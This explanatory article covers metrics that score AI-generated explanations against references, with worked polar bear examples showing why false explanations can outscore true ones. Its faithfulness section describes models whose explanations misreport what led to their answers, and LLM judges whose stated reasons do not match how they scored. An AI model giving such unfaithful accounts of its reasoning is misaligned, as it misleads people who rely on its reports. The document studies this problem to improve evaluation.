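# Scoring generated explanations against a trusted reference, and why a false explanation can score highly

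## Explanations, references and the four things a score might measure

A generated explanation is a text in which a language model says why a claim is true or false, or why an event happened. People read such explanations to decide whether to believe an answer, so researchers want to know how good they are. Because reading thousands of them by hand is slow and expensive, most evaluation relies on metrics, which are formulas or programs that give each explanation a numerical score. Many metrics measure how close the generated text is to a reference explanation, which is one that someone has chosen to trust.

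The most familiar use of these scores is to rank models, but they also shape what models learn. *Augur* (2025), a system for forecasting time series, has a large "teacher" model write causal explanations, scores them, and keeps only the best to train a smaller "student" model. Part of that score rewards causal graphs that overlap most with the others, so a mistake the teacher makes consistently would probably survive the filter. *Causal Distillation* (Muhebwa and Osman, 2025) also trains students on a teacher's explanations, then scores the students by how closely they match the teacher. Its metric, Causal Explanation Coherence (CEC), compares meanings instead of words.

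### Where references come from

Some references come from people. For *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) recruited 85 volunteers to explain three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which events make others more likely. A second group rated some of the resulting 250 explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers then used explanations with top marks on both as references.

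Other references come from a stronger model. Muhebwa and Osman worked with Climate-FEVER, which pairs 1,535 real claims about the climate with evidence sentences from Wikipedia. It contains no human explanations, so they had GPT-4 write them and treated the results as "ground truth". Researchers decide whether to trust such a reference, and the one example Muhebwa and Osman print gives some reason for caution. The claim is that sea ice is declining at both poles. GPT-4's explanation describes Antarctic ice growing and then shrinking, "thereby establishing a clear causal link to the claim", but the evidence reports only a trend, not a cause. Muhebwa and Osman warn that a student model may copy its teacher's mistakes.

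### Three candidates and a word count

Polar bears in Western Hudson Bay, the example used below, have declined along with the sea ice. According to the University of Toronto's *Polar bear population decline due to climate change-induced food shortages*, the bears spend less time hunting seals and more time fasting on land, so fewer cubs survive and the population falls. That population has roughly halved, according to Polar Bears International's *New Study Quantifies Link Between Sea Ice and Polar Bears* (2025), which describes an analysis of 42 years of data. Speare-Cole (2026), in *Rapid decline in Arctic sea ice*, notes that bears in Svalbard have stayed in good condition despite rapid ice loss, so the reference below refers only to "some populations".

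| Text | Wording | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice. When the ice melts earlier in the year, some populations of bears have less time to hunt and go longer without food. Fewer cubs then survive, and these populations shrink. | |
| Paraphrase (true) | Frozen ocean is where polar bears catch their prey. A shorter frozen season keeps certain groups on land, hungry, for more of the year. Mothers there raise fewer young, and their numbers fall. | 0.20 |
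| Reversal (false) | Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice. When some populations of bears have less time to hunt and go longer without food, the ice melts earlier in the year. Fewer cubs then survive, and these populations shrink. | 1.00 |
| Flood story (false) | Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice. When the ice melts earlier in the year, the sea rises and floods the dens of some populations of bears. Fewer cubs then survive, and these populations shrink. | 0.78 |

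The reversal swaps a cause with its effect, so that hungry bears melt the ice. Muhebwa and Osman found the same kind of error in their students' output, which had rising temperatures causing carbon dioxide emissions, so the example is less contrived than it looks. The flood story keeps most of the reference's vocabulary but substitutes a false mechanism. Sea ice already floats, so melting it barely changes the sea level.

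The last column holds ROUGE-1, a lexical overlap metric that counts the single words two texts share. Here it is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. The paraphrase has 33 words and the reference has 37, and they share seven, which gives 0.20. The reversal uses exactly the same words as the reference, so it gets a perfect score. Counting pairs of neighbouring words barely helps, because the swap breaks only three of the 36 pairs, and the reversal still scores 0.92 against 0.06 for the paraphrase. Negation also barely lowers the score, since a copy of the reference that ends "these populations do not shrink" scores 0.97 on single words.

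Real data show the same weakness. One volunteer in the study by Clinciu and colleagues wrote "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake", which raters gave a median of 7 out of 7 for both informativeness and clarity. BLEU, an overlap metric from machine translation, gave it 0.00 when counting runs of up to four words. It also gave 0.00 to "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT", which the raters gave a 1.

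### Tools that compare meaning

Sentence embeddings are the usual way around the problem of wording. A trained model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in a space of many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|},$$

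which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. "Frozen ocean" and "sea ice" can then count as close although they have no word in common. BERTScore, a widely used metric, does this for individual words and word fragments in their context. CEC does it for whole sentences.

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Given "the ice melts earlier" and "the ice melts later", a good one should assign a high probability to contradiction, whereas an embedding might capture only that the sentences are on the same subject. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a suite of metrics for step-by-step reasoning, uses an entailment model to check for steps that contradict an earlier step or the source text.

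A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade a text or choose the better of two. It can assess anything the prompt mentions, including truth, and many judges also write out reasons for their grades. Those reasons are generated explanations too, and have the same problems. In *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (2025) altered the reasons that several popular judges gave and checked whether the final score changed. They found that the reasons did not consistently reflect how the judges had reached their scores.

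### Similarity, coherence, correctness, faithfulness

A high score might mean any of four things, and papers in this area often run them together.

The simplest of the four is similarity to the reference, which is how closely the candidate resembles the trusted text in words or meaning. A similar candidate can still be false, like the reversal. A true candidate can also differ from the reference when it gives a cause the reference omits. For example, if a car skidded because the road was icy and the tyres were worn, but the reference mentions only the ice, a correct explanation about the tyres will look like a poor match.

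Coherence is how well the parts of an explanation fit together, whether or not they are true. The flood story is largely coherent because, in the story, melting leads to rising water, flooded dens and lost cubs. Only the opening sentence about hunting is unconnected to that chain. In contrast, "Polar bears hunt seals. Ice floats. Cubs are born in winter" is a list of true facts that lacks coherence, because the facts don't combine to explain a decline.

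Factual correctness is whether the statements are true, including the causal ones, which are easy to neglect. Almost every event in the reversal does happen. Ice melts earlier, and some bears go hungry for longer, but the stated link between them is false. A checker that looked up each event and ignored the "when" would find few errors.

A model's explanation is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, constructed cases in which an explanation can be false but faithful. They edited a model's knowledge, mostly by supplying a false fact in its context, such as that Rihanna is a researcher. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, the edited model should answer no, because she is a researcher. That explanation is false about Rihanna but faithful to the model. A second copy, edited so that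 Rihanna is a lawyer, should also answer no, but for that copy the researcher explanation is both false and unfaithful.

The reverse combination is probably more troublesome in practice. A model might call the polar bear claim true only because "polar bear" and "decline" often appear together in its training text, and then write a flawless paragraph about hunting seasons. Every sentence would be correct, but the paragraph would misreport where the answer came from, and its plausibility would do little to help a reader notice. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sets out the four combinations of sound or flawed model logic with a faithful or unfaithful explanation. A person who judges by plausibility alone reaches the right conclusion in only one of them, where the logic is sound and the explanation is faithful.

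Specialised metrics for faithfulness are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava tested six of them with their edited models, counting how often each gave the higher score to the faithful explanation in a pair. Random scoring would get 0.5. The best metric overall was Filler Tokens, which replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and records how far the model's confidence in its answer drops. On questions like the Rihanna one, it scored 0.83 with one model and 0.89 with the other, but on questions that needed several steps of reasoning it scored only 0.68 and 0.59. Another metric, which inserts mistakes into the reasoning, ranged from 0.40 to 0.64 across tasks. These figures come mainly from explanations that the researchers constructed to fit each edit, and in one of the four tasks the edits often failed.

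A popular alternative is to add a hint to the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that not mentioning the hint does not by itself prove the reasoning is unfaithful.

None of these methods compares an explanation with a reference about the world, and it is hard to see how such a comparison could work. The polar bear reference does not explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, so closeness to it cannot show whether the model's account of itself is honest.

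The field's terms do not distinguish these four things. Muhebwa and Osman use "faithfulness" to mean how well a generated explanation covers the reference, while Golovneva and colleagues use it to mean how closely the reasoning steps match the source text. CEC has "coherence" in its name, but its formula compares one text with another and does not measure whether the sentences of an explanation fit together.

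### How researchers test a metric

A metric itself needs testing, usually by checking how well its scores correlate with human ratings. Researchers have people rate a set of explanations, score the same set with the metric, and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Clinciu and colleagues found correlations with ratings of informativeness of 0.13 for four-word BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L (which measures the longest sequence of words in common), 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.39 for BLEURT, another metric that uses embeddings. The two metrics that compare meanings did better, but even 0.39 is a modest correlation.

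Even a metric that matched the human ratings perfectly would miss whatever the raters missed. Clinciu and colleagues dropped explanations on which the raters were split, and agreement among the raters was still only fair. They also asked how relevant the information was, which is different from whether it was true.

The other approach starts from texts whose errors are known, either because experts marked them or because the researchers put them there. The question is then whether the metric ranks the sound texts above the flawed ones, and a common measure of this is Somers' *D*. Take every pair made of one sound and one flawed text. Count the pairs in which the sound text scores higher, subtract those in which the flawed text scores higher, and divide by the number of pairs:

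$$D=\frac{N_{\text{right}}-N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{pairs}}}.$$

Suppose three sound explanations score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81, and three flawed ones score 0.90, 0.79 and 0.70. If we pair each sound explanation with each flawed one, the sound one scores higher in seven of the nine pairs and lower in two, so *D* is (7 − 2)/9, or about 0.56. *D* is 1 when every sound explanation scores higher than every flawed one, 0 when scores are unrelated to soundness, and negative when flawed explanations tend to score higher.

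Golovneva and colleagues chose Somers' *D* over the better-known Kendall's tau because of ties, and *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) follows them. Kendall's tau, in its simplest form, divides by all pairs, including pairs of two sound or two flawed texts, which have no right order. The six explanations above make 15 pairs, so even a perfect metric could reach only 9/15, or 0.6.

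Somers' *D* measures only how well a metric ranks sound texts above flawed ones. A metric that gave every sound text 0.91 and every flawed text 0.90 would score a perfect 1, though few people using it would notice the difference. *D* also depends on which errors the test contains, so a high value for repeated steps doesn't mean the metric can detect reversed causes.

ROUGE-1 scores both false polar bear explanations above the true one, so its *D* is −1. Three invented texts are not enough to evaluate a metric, but negative values also occur on real output. Golovneva and colleagues compared metrics with expert judgements of GPT-3's reasoning on a set of reading questions. BARTScore, which rates a text by how probable it is given another text, had a *D* of −0.835.

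## How alignment metrics compute a score

An alignment metric pairs parts of a generated explanation with parts of a reference and averages how similar the pairs are. CEC is one of the simplest such metrics. It uses sentence embeddings, cosines, maxima and averages, and several of the other metrics described below differ from it in only one of these.

### The CEC calculation

For a single explanation, Muhebwa and Osman compute CEC in five steps:

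1. Split the generated explanation into *n* sentences and the reference into *m* sentences.
2. Turn every sentence into an embedding, using the same model throughout.
3. For each generated sentence, compute its cosine similarity with every reference sentence and keep the highest. Average these *n* values.
4. For each reference sentence, compute its cosine similarity with every generated sentence and keep the highest. Average these *m* values.
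5. Take the mean of the two averages.

If **g**₁ to **g**ₙ are the embeddings of the generated sentences and **a**₁ to **a**ₘ those of the reference sentences, then

$$\mathrm{CEC}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\cos(\mathbf{g}_i,\mathbf{a}_j)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\cos(\mathbf{a}_j,\mathbf{g}_i)\right).$$

Suppose a model explains why polar bears are declining in two sentences: "Polar bears catch seals from the frozen sea. Fewer young bears survive, so some populations are getting smaller." The reference has three sentences, and the model's text has no counterpart to the middle one, which is about shorter hunting seasons and hunger. The cosines in this table are invented.

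| | Reference 1 (hunting from ice) | Reference 2 (less hunting, more hunger) | Reference 3 (fewer cubs, decline) | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated 1 (catching seals) | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Generated 2 (fewer young survive) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Best match | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.88 | |

The two generated sentences have best-match scores of 0.92 and 0.88, which average 0.90. The three reference sentences have best-match scores of 0.92, 0.58 and 0.88, which average 0.793. CEC is the mean of 0.90 and 0.793, or 0.847.

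CEC is below 0.90 because the model left out the mechanism, the only part that explains why the ice matters. If the model had added a sentence about hunger that matched the second reference sentence at 0.90, both averages and CEC would be 0.90, so the omission lowers CEC by 0.053. The reduction also depends on the number of sentences in the reference, because each one has a weight of 1/(2*m*) in the final score. With ten reference sentences, the same fall from 0.90 to 0.58 would lower CEC by only 0.016.

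Several sentences can share the same best match, so repetition carries no penalty. If the model writes its first sentence twice, the generated-to-reference average rises to 0.907, the other average stays the same, and CEC rises slightly to 0.850.

Muhebwa and Osman give the range of CEC as 0 to 1. Cosines can be negative, so the true minimum is −1, although scores near it are unlikely in practice. More seriously, they don't name their embedding model. A different model would produce different cosines for the same sentences, so CEC scores from two laboratories are comparable only if both used the same model.

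### Support and coverage

The two averages measure different things, and Muhebwa and Osman mix them up in their description. A high generated-to-reference average doesn't ensure that the explanation includes all the critical causal points, although they write that it does and call this direction "coverage". An explanation that consists only of "Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice", copied from the reference, has a perfect average of 1.00 in this direction but omits two of the three reference sentences.

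The generated-to-reference direction measures support, meaning whether the reference contains something similar to each sentence the model wrote. An invented sentence with no near match lowers this score. The reference-to-generated direction measures coverage, so its average falls when the model leaves something out. Muhebwa and Osman describe the latter direction as assessing "faithfulness and completeness", but of those two terms, completeness is the right one.

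The mix-up doesn't affect CEC, because the formula weights both directions equally. But in the polar bear example, anyone who reported the two halves separately under the paper's names would report a coverage of 0.90 for an explanation that leaves out the mechanism.

### Where the word "causal" comes from

No term in the formula stands for a cause, an effect or a link between them. The same five steps could compare any two texts, whether or not they explain anything. A word like "because" can affect the score only by changing the embedding of its sentence, where its effect is mixed with that of everything else the sentence says.

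Shuffling the sentences also leaves the score unchanged. Muhebwa and Osman present this as an advantage, and it is one when two explanations make the same points in a different order. But it fits awkwardly with the theory they base CEC on. That theory, explanatory coherence, comes from cognitive psychology, and in it the causal elements of an explanation connect with and support one another.

The "causal" in CEC describes the reference, which consists of GPT-4's explanations in terms of cause and effect. CEC measures how close another text comes to these explanations, sentence by sentence.

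### BERTScore and ROSCOE

The matching method is older than CEC. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) applied it to tokens (words and fragments of words) in *BERTScore* because they wanted a metric that recognises paraphrases. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore takes a candidate text and a reference. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different embeddings beside "river" and beside "loan". Each token then takes its best match in the other text. If **c**₁ to **c**ₙ are the embeddings of the candidate's tokens and **r**₁ to **r**ₘ those of the reference's tokens, then

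$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\cos(\mathbf{c}_i,\mathbf{r}_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\cos(\mathbf{r}_j,\mathbf{c}_i),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

*P* is precision, which corresponds to the support half of CEC, and *R* is recall, which corresponds to the coverage half. BERTScore combines them with a harmonic mean, which gives a lower score than CEC's plain average when the two differ. In the polar bear example, the harmonic mean is 0.843 and the plain average is 0.847. The gap is larger for an explanation with perfect support but a coverage of only 0.40, where the harmonic mean is 0.57 and the plain average is 0.70.

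Zhang and colleagues added two refinements that CEC lacks. The first optionally weights words by rarity, so that "seals" can count for more than "the". CEC gives every sentence the same weight, whether it states the mechanism or only introduces the topic. The second refinement rescales the scores, because raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range and a figure like 0.90 is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues scored a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences, took the average as a baseline *b*, and rescaled each score as (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With a baseline of 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50, halfway between unrelated text and a perfect match. Rescaling doesn't change the rankings. Muhebwa and Osman report no baseline for CEC, so a reader can't tell how far a score of 0.847 is above the score for unrelated text.

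ROSCOE is closer still to CEC. In 2022, three years before CEC, Golovneva and colleagues were already matching whole reasoning steps by their best cosine. They rescale each best match from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{align}(h_i\to r)=\frac{1+\max_j\cos(h_i,r_j)}{2},$$

where *hᵢ* is a step of the generated reasoning and *r* the reference. Several ROSCOE scores follow from this one quantity. If we treat each sentence of the polar bear example as a step, they come out as follows.

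| ROSCOE score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Alignment | average best match of the generated steps | 0.95 |
| Redundancy | lowest best match among the generated steps | 0.94 |
| Missing Step | lowest best match among the reference steps | 0.79 |

Reasoning Alignment is the support half of CEC on a different scale, and the omission doesn't affect it. Missing Step measures omissions, and it takes a minimum where CEC takes an average, so the other sentences in the reference don't dilute the effect of a missing one. Even in a reference of ten sentences, the missing sentence about hunger would still lower Missing Step to 0.79.

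Like CEC, another ROSCOE score, Informativeness-Step, averages the best matches in each direction and then averages the two results, but it compares the reasoning with the source text (the problem the model had to solve) instead of a reference. Replacing the source with the reference and undoing the rescaling gives exactly CEC. Muhebwa and Osman don't cite ROSCOE, so they may have arrived at the formula independently.

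Golovneva and colleagues also have a score that uses the source and the reference together. For each step, their Hallucination score multiplies the distance from the source (1 minus the alignment) by the distance from the reference, and subtracts the largest product from 1. A step scores badly only if it is far from both. In the example of the car that skidded on ice with worn tyres, the reference mentions only the ice. If the source text does mention the tyres, a sentence about them might align with the source at 0.95 and with the reference at 0.60. The product is 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.02, so the sentence barely lowers the score. CEC does not use the source, so it would count the sentence as a weak match.

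### Replacing the cosine with entailment

Sentences on the same subject tend to have a higher cosine similarity, even when neither supports the other. For example, "Polar bears have thick fur" and "Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice" might have a cosine of 0.5. One remedy is to keep the best-match formula but replace the cosine with the output of an entailment model.

Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, do this for systems that explain why a shopper would like a product. Their reference comes from the shopper's own review. A language model breaks the review into short statements about single attributes, such as "the material feels cheap", and the metric compares these with statements from the generated explanation. With *s′* for the *n* generated statements and *s* for the reference statements, precision is

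$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{l} f(s'_k,s_l),$$

and recall is the same formula with the two texts exchanged. In the version called StEnt, *f* is the probability of entailment. In StCoh, it is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction.

With StEnt, the sentence about fur would score close to 0, because nothing in the reference implies it. The order of the statements also matters, unlike with cosine similarity. "The material feels cheap and thin" implies "the material feels cheap", but not the reverse. Anyone implementing the metric therefore has to decide which statement is the premise. To measure support, it should be the reference statement, because the metric is checking whether the trusted text justifies what the model wrote.

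Subtracting the probability of contradiction looks like the obvious next improvement. An entailment probability is about 0 both for an irrelevant statement and for one that denies the reference, while StCoh can go as low as −1. In combination with best matching, however, the penalty mostly disappears. Suppose the model writes "The ice melts later in the year", and an entailment model returns these invented values:

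| Reference statement | Entailment | Contradiction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| The ice melts earlier in the year | 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.96 |
| Fewer cubs survive | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The formula keeps the highest difference, 0.00, which comes from a reference statement unrelated to the timing of the melt, so the contradiction in the second row does not affect the score. It would count only if the contradicted statement were the only one in the reference, or if every other reference statement also conflicted with the model's. To penalise contradictions reliably, a metric needs a separate term for the most contradictory pair.

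Comparing statements in pairs can also miss support that is spread over several reference statements. "Earlier melting leaves fewer cubs alive" follows from the polar bear reference as a whole, but no single sentence in it implies the statement. Another family of metrics in Kabongo and Guigue avoids this problem by giving a language model one generated statement and the full reference, and asking whether they are consistent.

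### Comparing structure

None of these formulas accounts for how the parts of an explanation connect. A metric that does so requires the reference and the generated explanation to represent those connections explicitly and in the same form.

One such form is the entailment tree, whose leaves are known facts and whose root is the statement to be explained. In an example from *MORSE* (Fu and Frank, 2023), one leaf is that some puddles are outside during the day. Combined with a second fact, it yields the intermediate conclusion that the puddles will receive sunlight. Adding a third fact yields the conclusion that they will get warmer, and adding a fourth yields the root, that they will gain heat energy.

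*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced a dataset of these trees for science questions, along with a way to score a generated tree against a reference tree. The program first decides which intermediate conclusion in one tree corresponds to which in the other, according to how much the sets of leaves beneath them overlap. It then computes four results:

- **Leaves:** whether the tree uses the right facts. The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
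- **Steps:** whether each conclusion rests on the right inputs. A step counts as correct only if its inputs match those in the reference exactly, and the score is again an F1.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** whether their wording means the same. BLEURT compares each pair of sentences, and a pair passes if it scores above 0.28.
- **Overall:** 1 if everything is correct, otherwise 0.

The step score can expose errors that sentence matching would miss. Asked whether a person can see someone in a dark room, one model picked the correct facts, called leaves, but combined them badly. From "a person is in a dark room" and "a person is looking into ...", it wrongly concluded that the person outside can see the person inside. Such errors were common. A model given exactly the facts it needed scored 99.0% on leaves but only 51.5% on steps.

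Some of that gap comes from the metric, because there is often more than one valid way to reach a conclusion. If the reference derives the root from three facts in one step, but the model combines two of them first and then adds the third, the model gets 100% for leaves and 0% for steps even though its reasoning is sound. The researchers checked 50 trees by hand and judged 58% fully correct, compared with 35.6% according to the metric.

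The links in an entailment tree are inferences, which need not be causal. We can conclude from a wet street that it rained, but the wet street didn't cause the rain. A metric for causal explanations has to compare causal links, which requires listing the events in a text and recording the causal links stated between them.

Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, score the links a model generates between events in a news article against human ratings of which pairs of events are causal. Each link is an ordered pair, and they add the reverse of every causal pair to the list of non-causal pairs. A model that reverses a causal link therefore makes two errors, missing the true link and asserting a false one.

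In the reversed polar bear explanation, hungry bears melt the ice. The reference contains three causal links: early melting causes hunger, hunger causes fewer cubs to survive, and fewer cubs cause the decline. Reversing each link gives three non-causal pairs. If only the first link is reversed in the explanation, two of the three causal pairs and two of the three non-causal pairs are correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two proportions, would be 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing, whereas ROUGE-1 gave the same text a perfect score.

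A person or a program has to extract the links first, and any mistakes carry over into the score. Koupaee and colleagues found that GPT-4o, prompted directly, identified causal links between the events of an article with a balanced accuracy of about 71%. When four copies of the model with different specialities debated the links, balanced accuracy reached 79%. Extracting links from an explanation that states them outright should be easier than inferring them from news reports, but these figures are a reason to check the extractor before trusting a metric built on it.

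*From Cause to Effect* (2026), which concerns chains of events in videos, tests structure without matching links. Its Causal-QA metric uses multiple-choice questions that can be answered only from the intermediate events. A separate language model tries to answer them using the generated chain but not the video, and its accuracy is the score. A chain that skips the intermediate events should score badly even if its beginning and end are perfect.

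### Scores that need no reference

References take a lot of work to write, and many questions don't have one. Some metrics therefore use only the explanation, or compare it with the claim or event it explains. *CaST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about videos, combines scoring with and without a reference. It instructs a language-model judge to grade logical consistency without considering the reference, and to grade separately how much of the reference the explanation covers.

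The simplest check is for contradictions between steps. ROSCOE's Self-Consistency score takes only the generated reasoning as input. An entailment model estimates the probability of contradiction for every pair of steps, and the score is 1 minus the highest value:

$$\text{Self-Consistency}=1-\max_{i}\max_{j<i}\,p_{\text{contr}}(h_i,h_j).$$

An explanation with three steps has three pairs of steps. If their probabilities of contradiction are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, the score is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, because only the highest probability counts. A companion score compares each step with the source text's sentences instead of with earlier steps, so it takes the source as a second input.

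An explanation can be free of contradictions without being coherent. For example, the list of unconnected facts about seals, floating ice and winter births should score close to 1 on Self-Consistency, since no two of the facts conflict.

*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) defines three similar properties. Each either holds or fails for a given explanation.

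- **Strong global coherence** holds if every sentence of the explanation entails the claim.
- **Weak global coherence** holds if no sentence contradicts the claim.
- **Local coherence** holds if no two sentences contradict each other.

Checking local coherence requires only the explanation. The global properties also depend on the claim and its true-or-false label, because a good explanation of why a claim is false will normally contradict it. Kotonya and Toni therefore treat the contradiction of a false claim as neutral.

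They then compared entailment models with people on explanations written by journalists. Five annotators judged a sample of 25, while the models judged the whole test set. The annotators found weak global coherence in 98% of the explanations, and the three models found it in 76% to 88%. The annotators found local coherence in 66%, and the models in 52% to 55%. But the annotators found strong global coherence in 77%, while the models found it in 1% to 9%.

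The definition itself probably causes most of that last gap. Several sentences in an explanation usually support its claim together. A good explanation of why polar bears are declining would include "Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice", even though that sentence alone doesn't entail the decline. Kotonya and Toni also gave the annotators a looser task, asking how relevant the explanation was to the claim rather than whether each sentence proved it.

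#### CEQ

The Causal Explanation Quality score, or CEQ, has a name confusingly close to CEC's but works quite differently. Du, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *e-CARE*, designed it for explanations that state a general principle behind a cause and its effect. If Tom heats a copper block in his hand and his fingers burn, the explanation is that copper conducts heat well. CEQ takes three texts as input, the cause *C*, the effect *E* and the generated explanation *X*, and measures how much the explanation strengthens the apparent connection between the other two:

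$$\mathrm{CEQ}=\mathrm{cs}(C,E\mid X)-\mathrm{cs}(C,E).$$

Here cs is an estimate of causal strength. To include the explanation, Du and colleagues attach its text first to the cause and then to the effect, and keep whichever gives the higher value:

$$\mathrm{cs}(C,E\mid X)=\max\left[\mathrm{cs}(C+X,E),\ \mathrm{cs}(C,E+X)\right].$$

The estimate itself comes from counting words. For a word *wᵢ* in the cause and a word *wⱼ* in the effect,

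$$\mathrm{cs}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\mathrm{Count}(w_i,w_j)}{\mathrm{Count}(w_i)\,\mathrm{Count}(w_j)^{0.66}},$$

where the counts come from a large corpus. Words that often occur together get a high value, and the denominator prevents common words from scoring highly just because they are everywhere. The strength for the two full texts is the sum over all pairs of words, divided by the number of words in the cause plus the number in the effect.

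Longer texts tend to get higher values because the number of pairs is the product of the two lengths, while the formula divides by their sum. If a cause and an effect have two words each and every pair has the same strength *s*, there are four pairs and four words, so the causal strength is *s*. Adding three words of explanation to the cause, each just as strongly connected to the effect, gives ten pairs and seven words and raises the strength to 1.43*s*. The explanation gets a positive CEQ even though its words are no more strongly connected to the effect than the original ones. When the cause and the effect are equally long, added words raise the score as long as their average connection to the effect is more than half as strong as that of the original words.

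The score also doesn't depend on the order of words in the explanation. "Copper conducts heat" and "heat conducts copper" get the same score because the formula counts word pairs. Even so, CEQ did better than lexical overlap metrics in Du and colleagues' own test, where people judged whether each explanation really explained its causal fact. CEQ's correlation with their judgements was still weak, at 0.25, compared with 0.03 for BLEU and 0.02 for ROUGE.

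#### CauCo

Parmar, Peh and Fernando (2025), in *ChainReaction*, train a model to recognise coherent causal chains instead of scoring them with a formula. Their system answers "why" questions about videos by first writing out a chain of events. In one chain, from a Tom and Jerry cartoon, Tom wants to stop Jerry and Nibbles from stealing a key, so he wants to bite the key, so he opens his mouth. To compute the CauCo score, a fine-tuned language model takes a chain like this and answers "True" if it is causally coherent and "False" if it isn't.

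The fine-tuning needs both correct and incorrect chains. GPT-4o drafted the correct chains from questions and answers written by people, and human checkers then compared them with the videos. Parmar and colleagues made the incorrect chains by altering correct ones in six ways: swapping the actors, negating an event, removing an event, reversing the order, changing the meaning of an event, and shuffling the chain. CauCo therefore needs reference chains during training, but not when it scores a new chain.

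Two of these alterations, reversing and shuffling, change only the order of the events. CEC would not detect either if each event were its own sentence. CauCo's training targets such changes directly, so it is the score in this group most clearly aimed at the direction of cause and effect.

It has no access to the video, though, which limits what it can detect. If a swap makes Jerry want the key in one event and Tom bite it in the next, the inconsistency may reveal the error. But a chain that swaps the two characters throughout still makes sense, even though it describes something that didn't happen.

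In its appendix, a later version of the paper, *Causal Chain-Guided Reasoning for Modular and Explainable Causal-Why Video Question Answering* (Parmar, Peh and Fernando, 2026), acknowledges that CauCo does not verify whether a chain matches the true causal mechanism in the video. Three people also judged 100 chains for causality. They agreed with one another about 85% of the time, and CauCo agreed with them about 80% of the time, so it came close to a human judge on the narrower question of whether a chain is coherent.

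## What the formulas imply: why a false explanation can score highly

Muhebwa and Osman acknowledge that CEC does not verify factual correctness, and that a causally coherent but false explanation can still score highly. They list this as a limitation but do not say why it happens. Most of the reason can be derived from the formula, without experiments.

### What goes into a score

An alignment metric takes two texts, the generated explanation *G* and the reference *R*, and returns a number:

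$$\text{score}=f(G,R).$$

Once *f* is fixed, including its embedding model, the same two texts always produce the same score. Suppose a model writes "The bridge closed on Monday because of high winds". The sentence is true if a gale closed the bridge and false if a lorry hit it, but *G* is identical in both cases. The actual cause can therefore change the score only by changing *R*, which requires the writer of the reference to have found out what happened.

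A metric of internal coherence, such as ROSCOE's Self-Consistency, takes only the generated explanation:

$$\text{score}=f(G).$$

Its score for the bridge sentence is the same whether a gale or a lorry closed the bridge. A better entailment model wouldn't help, because the information it would need isn't in the text.

The models inside these metrics learned from text about the world, so an entailment model might have learned that melting sea ice barely changes the sea level and give the flood story a lower score. But the metric would then be checking facts rather than measuring how the parts of a text fit together. It could also check only facts that were in the training text, which probably didn't include Monday's bridge closure.

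If an internal check finds a real contradiction, the explanation is at least partly false, because two statements that contradict each other can't both be true. An explanation without contradictions can still be false, since false statements can be consistent with one another.

The false explanations that get high CEC scores are the ones that resemble the reference. Muhebwa and Osman's wording suggests that they score highly because they are coherent, but under the formula, coherence doesn't raise the score. If a student wrote that a volcano covered the coast in ash, the bears' dens collapsed, and the population fell, the story would be coherent. It would probably still get a fairly low CEC against the polar bear reference, because its sentences share little with the reference except the subject.

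### A false reference, copied well

A word-for-word copy of the reference has a CEC of 1, whatever the reference contains. If the reference is false, the copy is also false but still gets the maximum score.

A student that corrects a mistake in the reference scores lower than one that copies it. Suppose a reference has ten sentences, one of them false. One student copies all ten and scores 1.00. Another copies the nine true sentences and corrects the tenth, and the corrected sentence has a cosine of 0.90 with the false one. The second student's explanation is entirely true, but it scores 0.99. A language-model judge that relies on a false reference can also score the true explanation below the false one.

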